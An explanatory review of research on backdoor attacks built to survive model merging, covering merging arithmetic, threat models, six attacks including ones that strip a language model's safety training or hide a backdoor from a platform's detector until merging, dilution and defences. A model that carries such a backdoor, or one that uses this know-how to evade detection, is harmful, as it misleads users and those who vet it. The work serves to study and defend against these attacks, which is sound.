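# Backdoor attacks that survive model merging

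## Model merging and backdoors

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. It requires no further training. For example, averaging the weights of a language model that is good at code and another that is good at mathematics can produce a single model that is good at both. This works often enough that people now use merging to build models from ones that others have published, using little compute.

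A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Backdoors are a problem for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger, whether or not they merge it. Merging changes the problem because the merge creator (the person or company that chooses and combines the models) scales down the downloaded model's weights and mixes them with those of other models before deployment. Whether a backdoor survives this depends on the details of the arithmetic.

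### Why people merge models

Merging usually starts with a base model, which a company has pretrained on a very broad dataset and released. Other people fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as recognising road signs or solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at others, so a developer who needs several tasks done must choose how to cover them all. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to design a backdoor specifically for merging, describes the drawbacks of the obvious options. Keeping a separate model for each task takes storage, and none of the models benefits from what the others have learned. Training one model on all the tasks requires collecting everybody's data and doing a much larger training run. A developer could also pool the predictions of several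 models (an ensemble), but then every query has to run through all of them. A merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the models that went into it, according to Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used metadata collected from the platform in February 2026 to build a family tree of 685,139 models. They found 14,455 merged models, or about 2 percent, and 243,502 fine-tuned ones. The share is rough, because their categories add up to about 29,000 more models than the tree contains. The "merge" label also covers some models that were not made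 by averaging weights. One of their examples lists an image encoder and a Qwen language model as its parents, and their architectures are too different for their weights to be averaged. The count also misses undeclared merges, because uploaders supply the labels, a system that *modelDNA* describes as "almost entirely on the honor system".

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model from Alibaba. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 2,625 fine-tuned derivatives of the same model, according to the page for one of them, githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*. That is about one merge for every 16 fine-tunes. The totals from Wei and colleagues give one for every 17 across the whole platform, so the figure of 160 is at least plausible.

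These are counts of uploads, and an upload may have hardly any users. mergekit-community's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Coder Merge Tool use*, an equal average of a coding model and a general one, shows three downloads in a month. The success of the most capable merges is better evidence that merging matters. Song and Zheng report that merged models reached the top ranks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, and that a free toolkit called MergeKit lets people without much expertise use advanced merging methods. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and IBM have proposed merging methods too. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacking merged language models that shares its first author with *BadMerging*, mentions companies that sell merging as a service and a Japanese mathematics model assembled from community fine-tunes on Hugging Face. Merged models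 are also often merged again. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues) describes an open-source community that improves its models by repeatedly merging existing ones, so a merged model containing a backdoor might well become an ingredient in the next.

### The merging formula

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the weights of the base model, laid out as one long list of numbers. Suppose $N$ people each fine-tune it and get weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. These fine-tuned models are the constituent models of the merge, or constituents for short. Each has a task vector, which is simply what fine-tuning changed:

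$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

The merge creator multiplies each task vector by a number $\lambda_i$, the merging coefficient, and adds the results to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \tau_i.$$

The two oldest methods use the same coefficient for every constituent. Simple averaging sets $\lambda = 1/N$, so the base weights cancel out and the merged weights are the average of the constituents' weights. Task arithmetic uses a fixed value, often about 0.3, regardless of the number of constituents. Zhang and colleagues report that averaging does better when the constituents come from the same domain, and task arithmetic does better when the domains differ.

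The choice between averaging and task arithmetic greatly affects how much of each constituent the merged model retains. Averaging keeps half of each task vector with two constituents and an eighth with eight, while task arithmetic keeps 30 percent in both cases. An attacker who publishes a model does not control these fractions.

Later methods refine the formula. AdaMerging gives each constituent a separate coefficient in each layer and tunes these coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled data as confident as possible. TIES trims each task vector and picks one direction for a weight when the constituents would change it in opposite directions. DARE deletes a random part of each task vector before adding it. People also combine these methods. The recipe that thlurte gives for *Qwen2.5-CodeMath-7B* applies DARE and TIES together to a coding model with a weight of 0.6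 and a mathematics model with a weight of 0.4, keeping 80 percent of the entries in each task vector.

It is not obvious that model merging should work, since the function a neural network computes is very non-linear in its weights, and averaging two good networks usually produces a bad one. One reason is that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, produces a network that behaves identically. A layer with only ten units has over 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. Two networks that started from different random weights will almost certainly have settled on different arrangements, so averaging them mixes units that play different roles.

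Fine-tuning from a shared base model avoids this, because each unit mostly keeps the job it had in the base model. The constituents also stay close together, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and $K$ limits how fast its slope can change, then for two models

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

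The averaged model can be worse than its two parents typically are, but only by an amount that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The bound applies to a single loss, so it doesn't guarantee that a merge of a code model and a mathematics model will be good at both. It does explain why the standard methods require models with the same architecture and the same base. That requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, since Wei and colleagues find that a small minority of models accounts for a disproportionate share of all derivatives. An attacker who fine-tunes one of the popular base models produces a model compatible with thousands of others.

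### Which weights fine-tuning changes

The formula treats all the numbers in a model the same way, but developers often hold many of them fixed. Two such cases come up throughout the research on merging attacks, one for images and one mostly for language.

The image case is the CLIP-type classifier. CLIP is a model from OpenAI that learned from pairs of images and captions, and it has two parts. A visual encoder $\mathcal{V}$ turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. A conventional classifier has a fixed set of outputs, one per class. A CLIP-type classifier instead receives the class names as text. To sort an image $x$ into one of the classes $c_1, \dots, c_k$, it computes the similarity scores

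$$\langle \mathcal{V}(x), \mathcal{T}(c_1)\rangle, \;\dots,\; \langle \mathcal{V}(x), \mathcal{T}(c_k)\rangle$$

and picks the class with the highest one. Give it the names of a hundred everyday objects and it sorts everyday objects; give it the names of road signs and it sorts road signs. This flexibility is why, as of 2024, almost all research on merging image models used CLIP-type classifiers.

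Developers who fine-tune such a model for a particular task normally train only the visual encoder and freeze the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training the text encoder brought no benefit, took more computation and damaged the model's ability to handle arbitrary lists of classes. Freezing it also makes merging simpler. If every constituent had its own text encoder, each would map "stop sign" to a different embedding, and the merged model would have to reconcile them. With the text encoder frozen, "stop sign" has the same embedding in the base model, in every constituent and in the merged model, and the merging formula applies only to the visual encoder. However, this also lets an attacker use the public base model to work out exactly where in the embedding space a triggered image has to land, even if someone else contributes the road-sign task.

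For language models, the common shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one such matrix $W$, with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA freezes $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. The fine-tuned layer then uses

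$$W + BA$$

in place of $W$ (most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this reduces the number of trainable values from about 16.8 million to 65,536, or 0.4 percent. LoRA is therefore cheap enough for people with modest hardware, and it works on image encoders too.

LoRA is one kind of adapter, a small trainable module attached to a frozen base model. Wei and colleagues count 270,177 adapters on Hugging Face, more than any other kind of derivative. LoRA adapters fit into the merging formula unchanged, since this layer's part of the task vector is just $BA$. But they restrict what a task vector can look like, and a malicious one made with LoRA has to fit its backdoor within the same restriction.

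### What a backdoor does, and how researchers measure it

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For an image classifier, this means adding training images that carry the trigger and labelling them with the attacker's chosen class, the target class. The attacker can also alter the training procedure itself. The trigger is typically a small patch. If $\delta$ is the pattern on the patch and $m$ is a mask that equals one where the patch sits and zero everywhere else, then the triggered version of an image $x$ is

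$$x \oplus t = \delta \odot m + (1 - m) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. All this says is that the patch replaces whatever was underneath it. The backdoored model classifies $x$ correctly and puts $x \oplus t$ in the target class.

Zhang and colleagues give an example involving road signs. An attacker publishes a model fine-tuned on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small images in 100 everyday categories. A merge creator combines it with other models, including a benign one that recognises German road signs. The merged model classifies an ordinary 120 km/h sign correctly, but classifies it as a stop sign when it carries the attacker's patch. This is an off-task attack because it targets a task that another constituent contributed. An on-task attack targets the malicious constituent's own task, for example by making the merged model classify images with the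 patch as "aquarium fish", a CIFAR100 category.

In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase in the prompt. *RogueMerge* gives the example of a single keyword that causes a model to produce a specific harmful output when it otherwise answers normally. Chen and colleagues study an arguably worse version, in which the trigger switches off a model's safety training. The model refuses dangerous requests until the trigger appears and then complies with them, so the attacker doesn't need to decide in advance what the model will say.

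The main measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This is easy to count for a classifier, as long as the test excludes images that already belong to the target class, since assigning them to that class is correct. For a language model, evaluators have to define success, which is straightforward if the attacker wants one fixed sentence but much harder if the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests in general.

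Researchers measure both an attack's success rate and the merged model's accuracy on clean inputs, meaning inputs without the trigger. Success rate alone is not enough, because a model that answered "stop sign" to every image would score 100 percent and nobody would use it. The sensible baseline for clean accuracy is a clean merge, which uses the same recipe and the same other constituents but has a benign model in place of the malicious one. Merging itself usually lowers accuracy, so a comparison with a single fine-tuned model would wrongly attribute that loss to the attack. The clean merge is also a useful baseline for the success rate, because a trigger that fools it too exploits an existing weakness rather than a planted one. Zhang and colleagues report raw success rates in *RogueMerge* on the grounds that the base model and the clean merge both strongly resist the attacks they test.

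### Can one constituent control the merged model?

Suppose that exactly one constituent is malicious. Separating its task vector $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ from the others turns the merging formula into

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\tau_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_j \tau_j.$$

The attacker chooses only $\tau_{\text{adv}}$. The merge creator chooses $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$, which may be small, and the rest of the final sum comes from people who have no interest in the backdoor. Ordinary backdoors don't survive this. Zhang and colleagues found that existing attacks which worked well on a single model all fell below a 20 percent success rate after merging. If every backdoor behaved this way, merging would be a fairly good defence against them without any extra work.

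Those attacks were not designed for merging. The attack in *BadMerging* was, and its success rate exceeded 90 percent for both on-task and off-task targets with only one malicious model in the merge. For language models, Zhang and colleagues report in *RogueMerge* that their method raised backdoor success from 20 percent to 100 percent, in experiments covering six merging algorithms and more than 170 merged models. Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor that is inactive in the attacker's own model and becomes active only after someone merges that model.

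All of these figures come from people testing their own attacks on merges they built themselves, so they show what is possible rather than what has happened in practice. An attacker can evidently find some $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ that survives some merges, but the risk to a merge creator depends on whether the attacker can find one that works without knowing the coefficients or the other constituents, and whether it would look normal to someone who inspected it before merging.

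## What the attacker knows and controls

How hard it is to attack a merge depends on how the malicious model gets into it and how much the attacker can learn beforehand. Security researchers state their assumptions about both in a threat model, along with the attacker's goal.

### Two routes into a merge

In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues describe two ways a backdoored model can enter a merge. In the first, the attacker uploads the model to an open hub such as Hugging Face, with evidence that it beats its competitors at some useful task, and a merge creator downloads it together with other people's models. In the second, several parties, such as companies, each fine-tune a model on private data and share only the weights for a joint merge, but one of them has secretly planted a backdoor in its model.

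In a joint merge, the malicious model is almost certain to be included, and the attacker probably knows something about what the partners' models do, but the partners also know whom to suspect. On a hub, the attacker can stay anonymous but has to compete for attention, and may never learn who used the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows equally little about the other models in both cases. This is a cautious choice, since an attack that works without any knowledge of the partners should also work for a participant who has some.

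Later research focuses on the hub. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, consider a developer who uploads a backdoored language model and waits for someone to merge it. Chen and colleagues, whose attack is called SMOKE, add a third party, a platform that tests models for backdoors before releasing them. The platform can detect a backdoor but lacks the data and computing power to remove one, and the attacker doesn't know which detector the platform uses. Chen and colleagues therefore aim for a backdoor that stays inactive until after the merge.

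After the merge, someone still has to show the trigger to the deployed model, for example by sticking a patch on a road sign or typing a keyword into a chatbot. An attacker who uploaded the malicious model to a hub must first find out which systems contain it. Public merges often list their constituents, but a company that merges models privately may reveal nothing. The TrojanMerge attack in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it has no trigger. It makes the merged model comply with harmful requests from anyone, so it is not strictly a backdoor, and the harmful behaviour is easier to notice once the model is in use.

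### What the attacker cannot see

The other constituents together add $\epsilon = \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_j \tau_j$ to the merged model. The attacker has to choose $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ without knowing $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$, how many other constituents there are, what tasks they perform, what their weights are or what coefficients the merge creator gives them. The attacker also doesn't know the merging algorithm. TIES and DARE alter $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ before it is added, so the merged model might not contain even a scaled-down copy of it. The attacker therefore needs one task vector that works for a wide range of coefficients, constituents and algorithms.

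Research on defences makes similar assumptions. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), the attacker supplies backdoored models without knowing the other models or the merging algorithm. The defender has a set of models but does not know whether any of them contains a backdoor, or where in the weights it might be.

The attacker usually knows the base model. Yuan and colleagues assume complete knowledge of its architecture and weights, which is reasonable when a company has published both. But popular base models also circulate in versions that other people have trained further, and an attacker can't be sure which version a merge creator will use. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by preparing a malicious task vector for the original Llama 3 8B and merging it with constituents fine-tuned from a further-trained version.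 Backdoor success fell from 99.3 percent to 84.3 percent. The test covered only one pair of closely related base models, so it doesn't show how different the two can be before the attack fails.

For an off-task attack on an image classifier, the attacker must also know the name of the target class and have a few pictures of it, but doesn't need to know the other classes in the target task. For example, someone who wants road signs misread as stop signs can prepare the attack without knowing which road-sign dataset another contributor will use.

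### Six sets of assumptions

Four of the six attacks in the table require only one malicious constituent model. The exceptions are TrojanMerge and MergeBackdoor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed MergeBackdoor for image and language models in *From Purity to Peril*.

| Attack | Constituents the attacker controls | Data the attacker needs | What the attacker must know about the merge | What counts as success |
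|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, Zhang and colleagues | One | Images for its own task; for an off-task attack, also the target class name and a few pictures of that class | The base model | The merged model puts triggered images in the target class |
| Merge Hijacking, Yuan and colleagues | One | Several small public datasets and data for its own task | The base model | The merged model gives one fixed output to triggered prompts on every merged task |
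| RogueMerge, Zhang and colleagues | One | Data for its own task; for some goals, a small collection of public attack prompts | The base model, at least approximately | The merged model gives a fixed output to triggered prompts; other versions make it comply with harmful requests, follow injected instructions or reveal its hidden instructions |
| MergeBackdoor, Wang and colleagues | At least two, trained together | Clean and triggered examples for its constituents' tasks | That the merge will combine its constituents | Each constituent ignores the trigger; the merged model assigns the attacker's label |
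| TrojanMerge, Li and colleagues | Two | Safe and unsafe prompts | That the merge will combine its two constituents with similar coefficients | Each constituent refuses harmful requests; the merged model complies without a trigger |
| SMOKE, Chen and colleagues | One | 200 harmful requests paired with safe answers and 200 paired with harmful answers | The base model | The malicious constituent refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger; the merged model complies when the trigger is present |

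The attacker needs little data. For Merge Hijacking, Yuan and colleagues used 125 examples from each of four public datasets, none of which belonged to the partners' tasks, and another 500 from the malicious model's own task. The backdoor version of RogueMerge uses 5,000 triggered prompts made from the attacker's own task data, but still requires nothing from the other participants.

Controlling two constituents is a much stronger assumption, because the same merge creator has to pick both. Chen and colleagues describe MergeBackdoor as requiring control of every constituent, which seems to overstate the requirement. Wang and colleagues published evaluation instructions that include merges of their paired models with additional clean ones, and they report in their conference slides that the attack remains effective in merges of more than two models.

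Merge settings can also favour the attacker, even when the threat model doesn't mention them. Where Li and colleagues don't specify the settings for TrojanMerge, they tried different combinations and used the one that produced the most harmful responses. A real merge creator would choose settings that make the model useful, so some of the TrojanMerge figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

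Success rates are hard to compare across the rows, even when the threat models look alike, because the papers define success differently. An attack succeeds in Merge Hijacking if the model prints a fixed sequence of words, and in SMOKE if the model complies with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues measure that compliance mainly by checking responses for keywords.

### Ordinary backdoors and federated learning

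An ordinary backdoor is the special case in which $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. The victim deploys the attacker's model unchanged, so the attacker can test the trigger on that exact model before publishing it. When the victim merges the model with others, the attacker can only test the trigger beforehand on trial merges that use guessed coefficients and substitutes for the other models.

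Federated learning is a closer relative. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on local data and returns the change, and the server combines the changes and starts again. If $w_i$ is the weight that the server gives to participant $i$, then round $t$ amounts to

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + \sum_i w_i\,\tau_i^{(t)}.$$

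In both federated learning and merging, an attacker contributes one term of a sum. But a federated participant receives the updated model at the start of every round, and can check whether the backdoor survived and send a stronger one if it didn't. A merge has one round, and the attacker gets no reply from the merge creator. Zhang and colleagues add in *BadMerging* that attackers in federated learning typically know which task everyone is training for and have access to benign participants' gradients (the directions in which their training moves the weights). In another version of federated learning, where participants' data differ, the attacker still shares part of the network with the others and can tune the attack to it.

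On a public hub, however, an attacker may be able to get similar feedback more slowly by downloading published merges that contain the malicious model and trying the trigger on them. The attacker could then upload an improved version. Zhang and colleagues include this possibility in neither of their threat models, so a patient attacker might know more than the ones they study.

### Would anyone choose the malicious model?

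The attack fails unless a merge creator picks the malicious model. *RogueMerge* makes the most direct argument that this could happen. Zhang and colleagues claim that merge creators choose models for their usefulness and largely don't verify where they come from. Their example is the Japanese mathematics model mentioned earlier, whose creators selected community models for their Japanese and their mathematical reasoning. This single case shows what abilities creators look for, but not how they choose between several models that all have them. Download counts, leaderboard positions and a familiar uploader may well influence that choice, and an unknown attacker would start with none of these advantages.

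The malicious model must at least perform well on its advertised task. Yuan and colleagues assume that the victim will check this before merging. In their default experiment, the task is deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Judging by their figures, the malicious model and a clean one both scored 80.8 percent, so this check would not have distinguished them.

Results were less favourable on a harder task, following instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured malicious models' performance as a percentage of the base model's score. A clean fine-tuned model reached 226 percent, and their own backdoored model reached 232 percent. Merge Hijacking reached 162 percent, well above the base model but too low to compete with clean fine-tunes. The model backdoored with *LoBAM*, an attack designed for image models, scored only 71 percent, so a merge creator would have been better off with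 the base model. Zhang and colleagues were promoting their own attack over the rivals they tested, but their results show that a backdoor can survive merging and still be useless to an attacker because nobody would select the model that carries it.

TrojanMerge has a similar problem. Its changes to the constituent models lower their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this degradation minimal, but it doesn't look minimal for the Mistral models, whose scores fell from about 64 percent to below 50. A merge creator who compared candidates on a standard test would probably reject those two models without suspecting an attack.

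In *RogueMerge*, merges containing the backdoored model scored higher on average than clean merges. When the merge creator used task arithmetic, they averaged 132 percent of the base model's score, compared with 123 percent for clean merges. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the attack's training procedure, which rewards good performance under simulated merging. An honest developer could presumably train for this too, but if only attackers do, a merge creator who tries several candidates and keeps the best result would tend to select the malicious one.

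Sharing a base model with the partners is an easier condition to meet, since an attacker can start from a popular one. Computing power may be another obstacle. *LoBAM* argues that earlier attacks assumed an attacker with enough hardware to fine-tune an entire model, which becomes less plausible as models grow. This objection is weaker for the newer language-model attacks. Yuan and colleagues use LoRA, and Wang and colleagues list 24 compute-hours per dataset for training their malicious language models on a machine with two graphics cards.

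Researchers agree less about what a normal merge looks like. Li and colleagues say that merging two models is the dominant practice, while Zhang and colleagues say in *RogueMerge* that merging three to five tasks is common. Neither group supports its claim with a count of real merges. Zhang and colleagues also treat coefficients between 0.25 and 0.4 as typical. The two community recipes described earlier used weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so the assumed range may be pessimistic for the attacker, at least for merges of two models.

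Some of the experiments use partners that the attackers didn't make. Chen and colleagues merged a malicious version of Qwen-3.5-9B with one or both of two community models, OmniCoder-9B and Harmonic-9B. With the trigger present, the merged models complied with at least 93 percent of harmful requests under all three merging algorithms tested. This makes it less likely that the attack depends on specially prepared partners, but Chen and colleagues still chose which models to merge and how. As a defense, they suggest that developers get models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. This would rule out most of the community fine-tunes that make merging attractive.

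Zhang, Yuan, Chen and their colleagues all argue from hypothetical scenarios, and their threat models include no documented attack of this kind outside research. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a merge creator who never came across the trigger would have nothing to report.

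## Why ordinary backdoors fade in a merge

If an attacker backdoors a model without planning for a merge, the backdoor often stops working in the merged model. This is mainly because the merge creator multiplies the attacker's weight changes by a small number, which often leaves them too weak to override what the image shows.

### Dilution

Suppose the attacker also fine-tuned an honest version of the malicious model, for the same task but without the backdoor, and call its task vector $\tau_{\text{clean}}$. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, call the difference between the two versions the backdoor vector:

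$$b = \tau_{\text{adv}} - \tau_{\text{clean}}.$$

Replacing $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ with $\tau_{\text{clean}} + b$ in the merging formula gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \Big[\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\tau_{\text{clean}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_j \tau_j\Big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, b.$$

The part in brackets is the clean merge, so merging a backdoored model gives the clean merge plus only a fraction $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ of the backdoor vector. This weakening is called dilution. The equation is exact if the merge creator fixes the coefficients in advance, as in averaging and task arithmetic, but not for TIES or DARE.

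When task arithmetic adds only 30 percent of the backdoor vector, the trigger can fail on nearly every image, not just 70 percent of them, because a classifier picks whichever class has the highest score. Pawlak and colleagues added increasing multiples of a backdoor vector to a clean fine-tuned model and found that the attack success rate rose sharply, while accuracy on clean images barely changed.

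Merging scales down the useful part of the task vector too, but the model's skill doesn't disappear along with the backdoor, probably because the base model has a head start on the useful task. In Zhang and colleagues' *BadMerging* experiments, CLIP averaged 59 percent accuracy on the six tasks before any fine-tuning, and merging with task arithmetic raised this to 77 percent. The backdoor has no such head start, because nothing in CLIP's original training connects an arbitrary patch with aquarium fish.

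### How triggered images move

Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ in merges containing a backdoored model and plotted the visual encoder's embeddings of triggered images. Because the text encoder is frozen, only the image embeddings change.

At $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$, the embeddings of triggered images form a compact cluster in the target class's region, regardless of what the images show. At $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$, the merged model contains only the base model and the benign task vectors, which do not encode the trigger, so the embeddings scatter according to the images' original content. As the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, each embedding moves gradually towards the cluster. Zhang and colleagues call this the interpolation property, and they observed it for two different attacks on each of two datasets.

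This gives a simple way to estimate when a backdoor fails. Let $m(\lambda)$ be the target class's lead over the true class on one triggered image, meaning the target's similarity score minus the true class's score when $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = \lambda$. If the embedding moved in a straight line at a steady rate, the lead would too:

$$m(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,m(0) + \lambda\,m(1).$$

Real embeddings only roughly follow such a line, and some third class may overtake both of the others along the way.

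### A toy example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that without the malicious constituent the true class leads by 4 points, so $m(0) = -4$, and that with the backdoor at full strength the target class leads by 6, so $m(1) = 6$. Then

$$m(\lambda) = -4 + 10\lambda.$$

| How the victim uses the malicious model | $\lambda$ | Target class's lead | Does the trigger work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | +6 | Yes |
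| Average of two models | 0.5 | +1 | Yes |
| Task arithmetic | 0.3 | −1 | No |
| Average of eight models | 0.125 | −2.75 | No |

The backdoor works whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. An attacker who tested only the malicious model would see a comfortable lead and no sign that it would vanish in most merges. The example also suggests that merging just two models may not dilute a backdoor enough to remove it.

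Real images differ in how strongly they resemble their true class, so their starting leads and thresholds differ too. The attack success rate is the share of images whose threshold is below the coefficient the merge creator used, so a diluted backdoor can still work on a few images.

An attacker can do better in this example by making the backdoor vector larger, which increases the 10, or by choosing a trigger that already partly fools the base model, which brings the −4 closer to zero.

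### The 2024 test

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing attacks with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task. They fine-tuned CLIP with the ViT-B/32 visual encoder, the smallest of the three they used. They then merged the backdoored model with five benign ones, which recognised car models, general scenes, satellite images, German road signs and breeds of pet. The trigger was a patch covering 1 percent of the image.

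BadNets, the simplest of the four attacks, poisons the training data with a fixed patch. LabelConsistent poisons only images that already belong to the target class. TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor optimise the pattern on the patch. RegMean is a merging method that chooses coefficients to keep the merged model's internal activations close to those of the models it combines. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

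| Attack | Malicious model alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 |
| LabelConsistent | 89.49 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.36 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 5.53 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 |

With ImageNet100 as the attacker's task, the success rate under task arithmetic fell to 1.09 percent for BadNets and 25.07 percent for Dynamic Backdoor. BadNets still had a slight effect, since a merge with no backdoored model scored 0.18 percent. Zhang and colleagues give an overall figure of under 20 percent, which is slightly too low for Dynamic Backdoor, though its success rate still fell a long way from 100 percent.

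Dynamic Backdoor probably held up best because it optimises its trigger during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resulting patch may have some effect even when $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$. When they averaged models fine-tuned for the same task, the older attacks' success quickly dropped to zero as the number of models grew and each one's share shrank.

### Do the other constituents cancel the backdoor?

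The benign constituents might also be removing the backdoor by pushing the weights in the opposite direction. Researchers check this with the cosine similarity between task vectors,

$$\cos(\tau_i, \tau_j) = \frac{\langle \tau_i, \tau_j\rangle}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert\,\lVert\tau_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues found an average of only 0.042 between models fine-tuned for different tasks.

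Suppose all six task vectors in a merge have the same length and the merge creator uses task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$. The malicious task vector contributes 0.3 of its length in its own direction, and the five benign ones together add $5 \times 0.3 \times 0.042 \approx 0.06$ in that direction. The benign vectors therefore slightly reinforce the malicious change instead of cancelling it, and the backdoor weakens mainly because of scaling.

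This calculation is limited because the cosine describes the whole task vector, and the backdoor vector is only a part of it. Perpendicular task vectors also still change the model. Five of them at $\lambda = 0.3$ add up to a change of about $0.3\sqrt{5} \approx 0.67$ of one task vector's length, over twice what the malicious model contributes. Because the network is non-linear, the combined change could affect how it responds to the trigger.

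Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that the effect is small. They optimised a patch to fool the base model on CIFAR100 images, then tried it on a merge of benign models, none of them trained on CIFAR100. It still worked on 96 percent of images under task arithmetic. A patch aimed at a class of car worked on only 61 percent when the merge included a benign car model. The two patches aren't strictly comparable, because the second was made with less information about the task. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the car model, which makes sense, since a model trained to recognise cars should be harder to fool about them. The success rate of their own attack, which they designed for merging, also fell from 100 percent with two merged tasks to 92.5 percent with eight, at a constant $\lambda = 0.3$.

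Models fine-tuned for the same task are much more alike. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosine similarities of about 0.55 between them. In the idealised case where $N$ models learn exactly the same useful task vector $\tau$ and only one has a backdoor, their average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + \frac{b}{N}.$$

The merged model keeps the entire skill but only a fraction of the backdoor, which makes averaging an appealing way to clean up a model suspected of having one.

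### Merging as a cure

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) propose averaging the weights of a backdoored text model with those of other models, collected from places such as public hubs. They hypothesize that including several other models weakens the backdoor in any single one. The other models don't have to be clean, as long as any backdoors in them use different triggers. The averaging formula explains why this could work. If two of ten models contain unrelated backdoors, the average contains a tenth of each, and neither strengthens the other.

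Zhang and colleagues say this work's results are consistent with their own finding that existing attacks fail on merged models. The 20 percent starting point in *RogueMerge* suggests the same is true of merged language models.

### Evidence that ordinary backdoors survive

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, by Yang, Tang and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion. They used the same type of CLIP model and merged six tasks, but created their backdoors with TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers (the type of network in the model's visual encoder). They backdoored two of the six constituents, those for aerial scenes (RESISC45) and satellite images (EuroSAT). Plain averaging gave each constituent a coefficient of one sixth, but the triggers still worked on 86 percent and 100 percent of images.

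These raw figures overstate the backdoors' effect, because the triggers also fool clean models. Yang and colleagues don't report a merge made entirely of clean models, which would be the natural baseline. However, they backdoored different constituents in different experiments, so we can compare merges in which a task's own constituent was clean with merges in which it was backdoored. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for plain averaging. This comparison assumes that they used the same trigger for a given task throughout.

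| Task | Clean model alone | Merge with this task's constituent clean | Merge with this task's constituent backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2 | 1 | 50–54 |
| RESISC45, aerial scenes | 42 | 16–19 | 80–86 |
| DTD, textures | 23 | 22–26 | 72–74 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 21 | 36–61 | 68–69 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 36 | 72–89 | 93 |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 24 | 83–86 | 100 |

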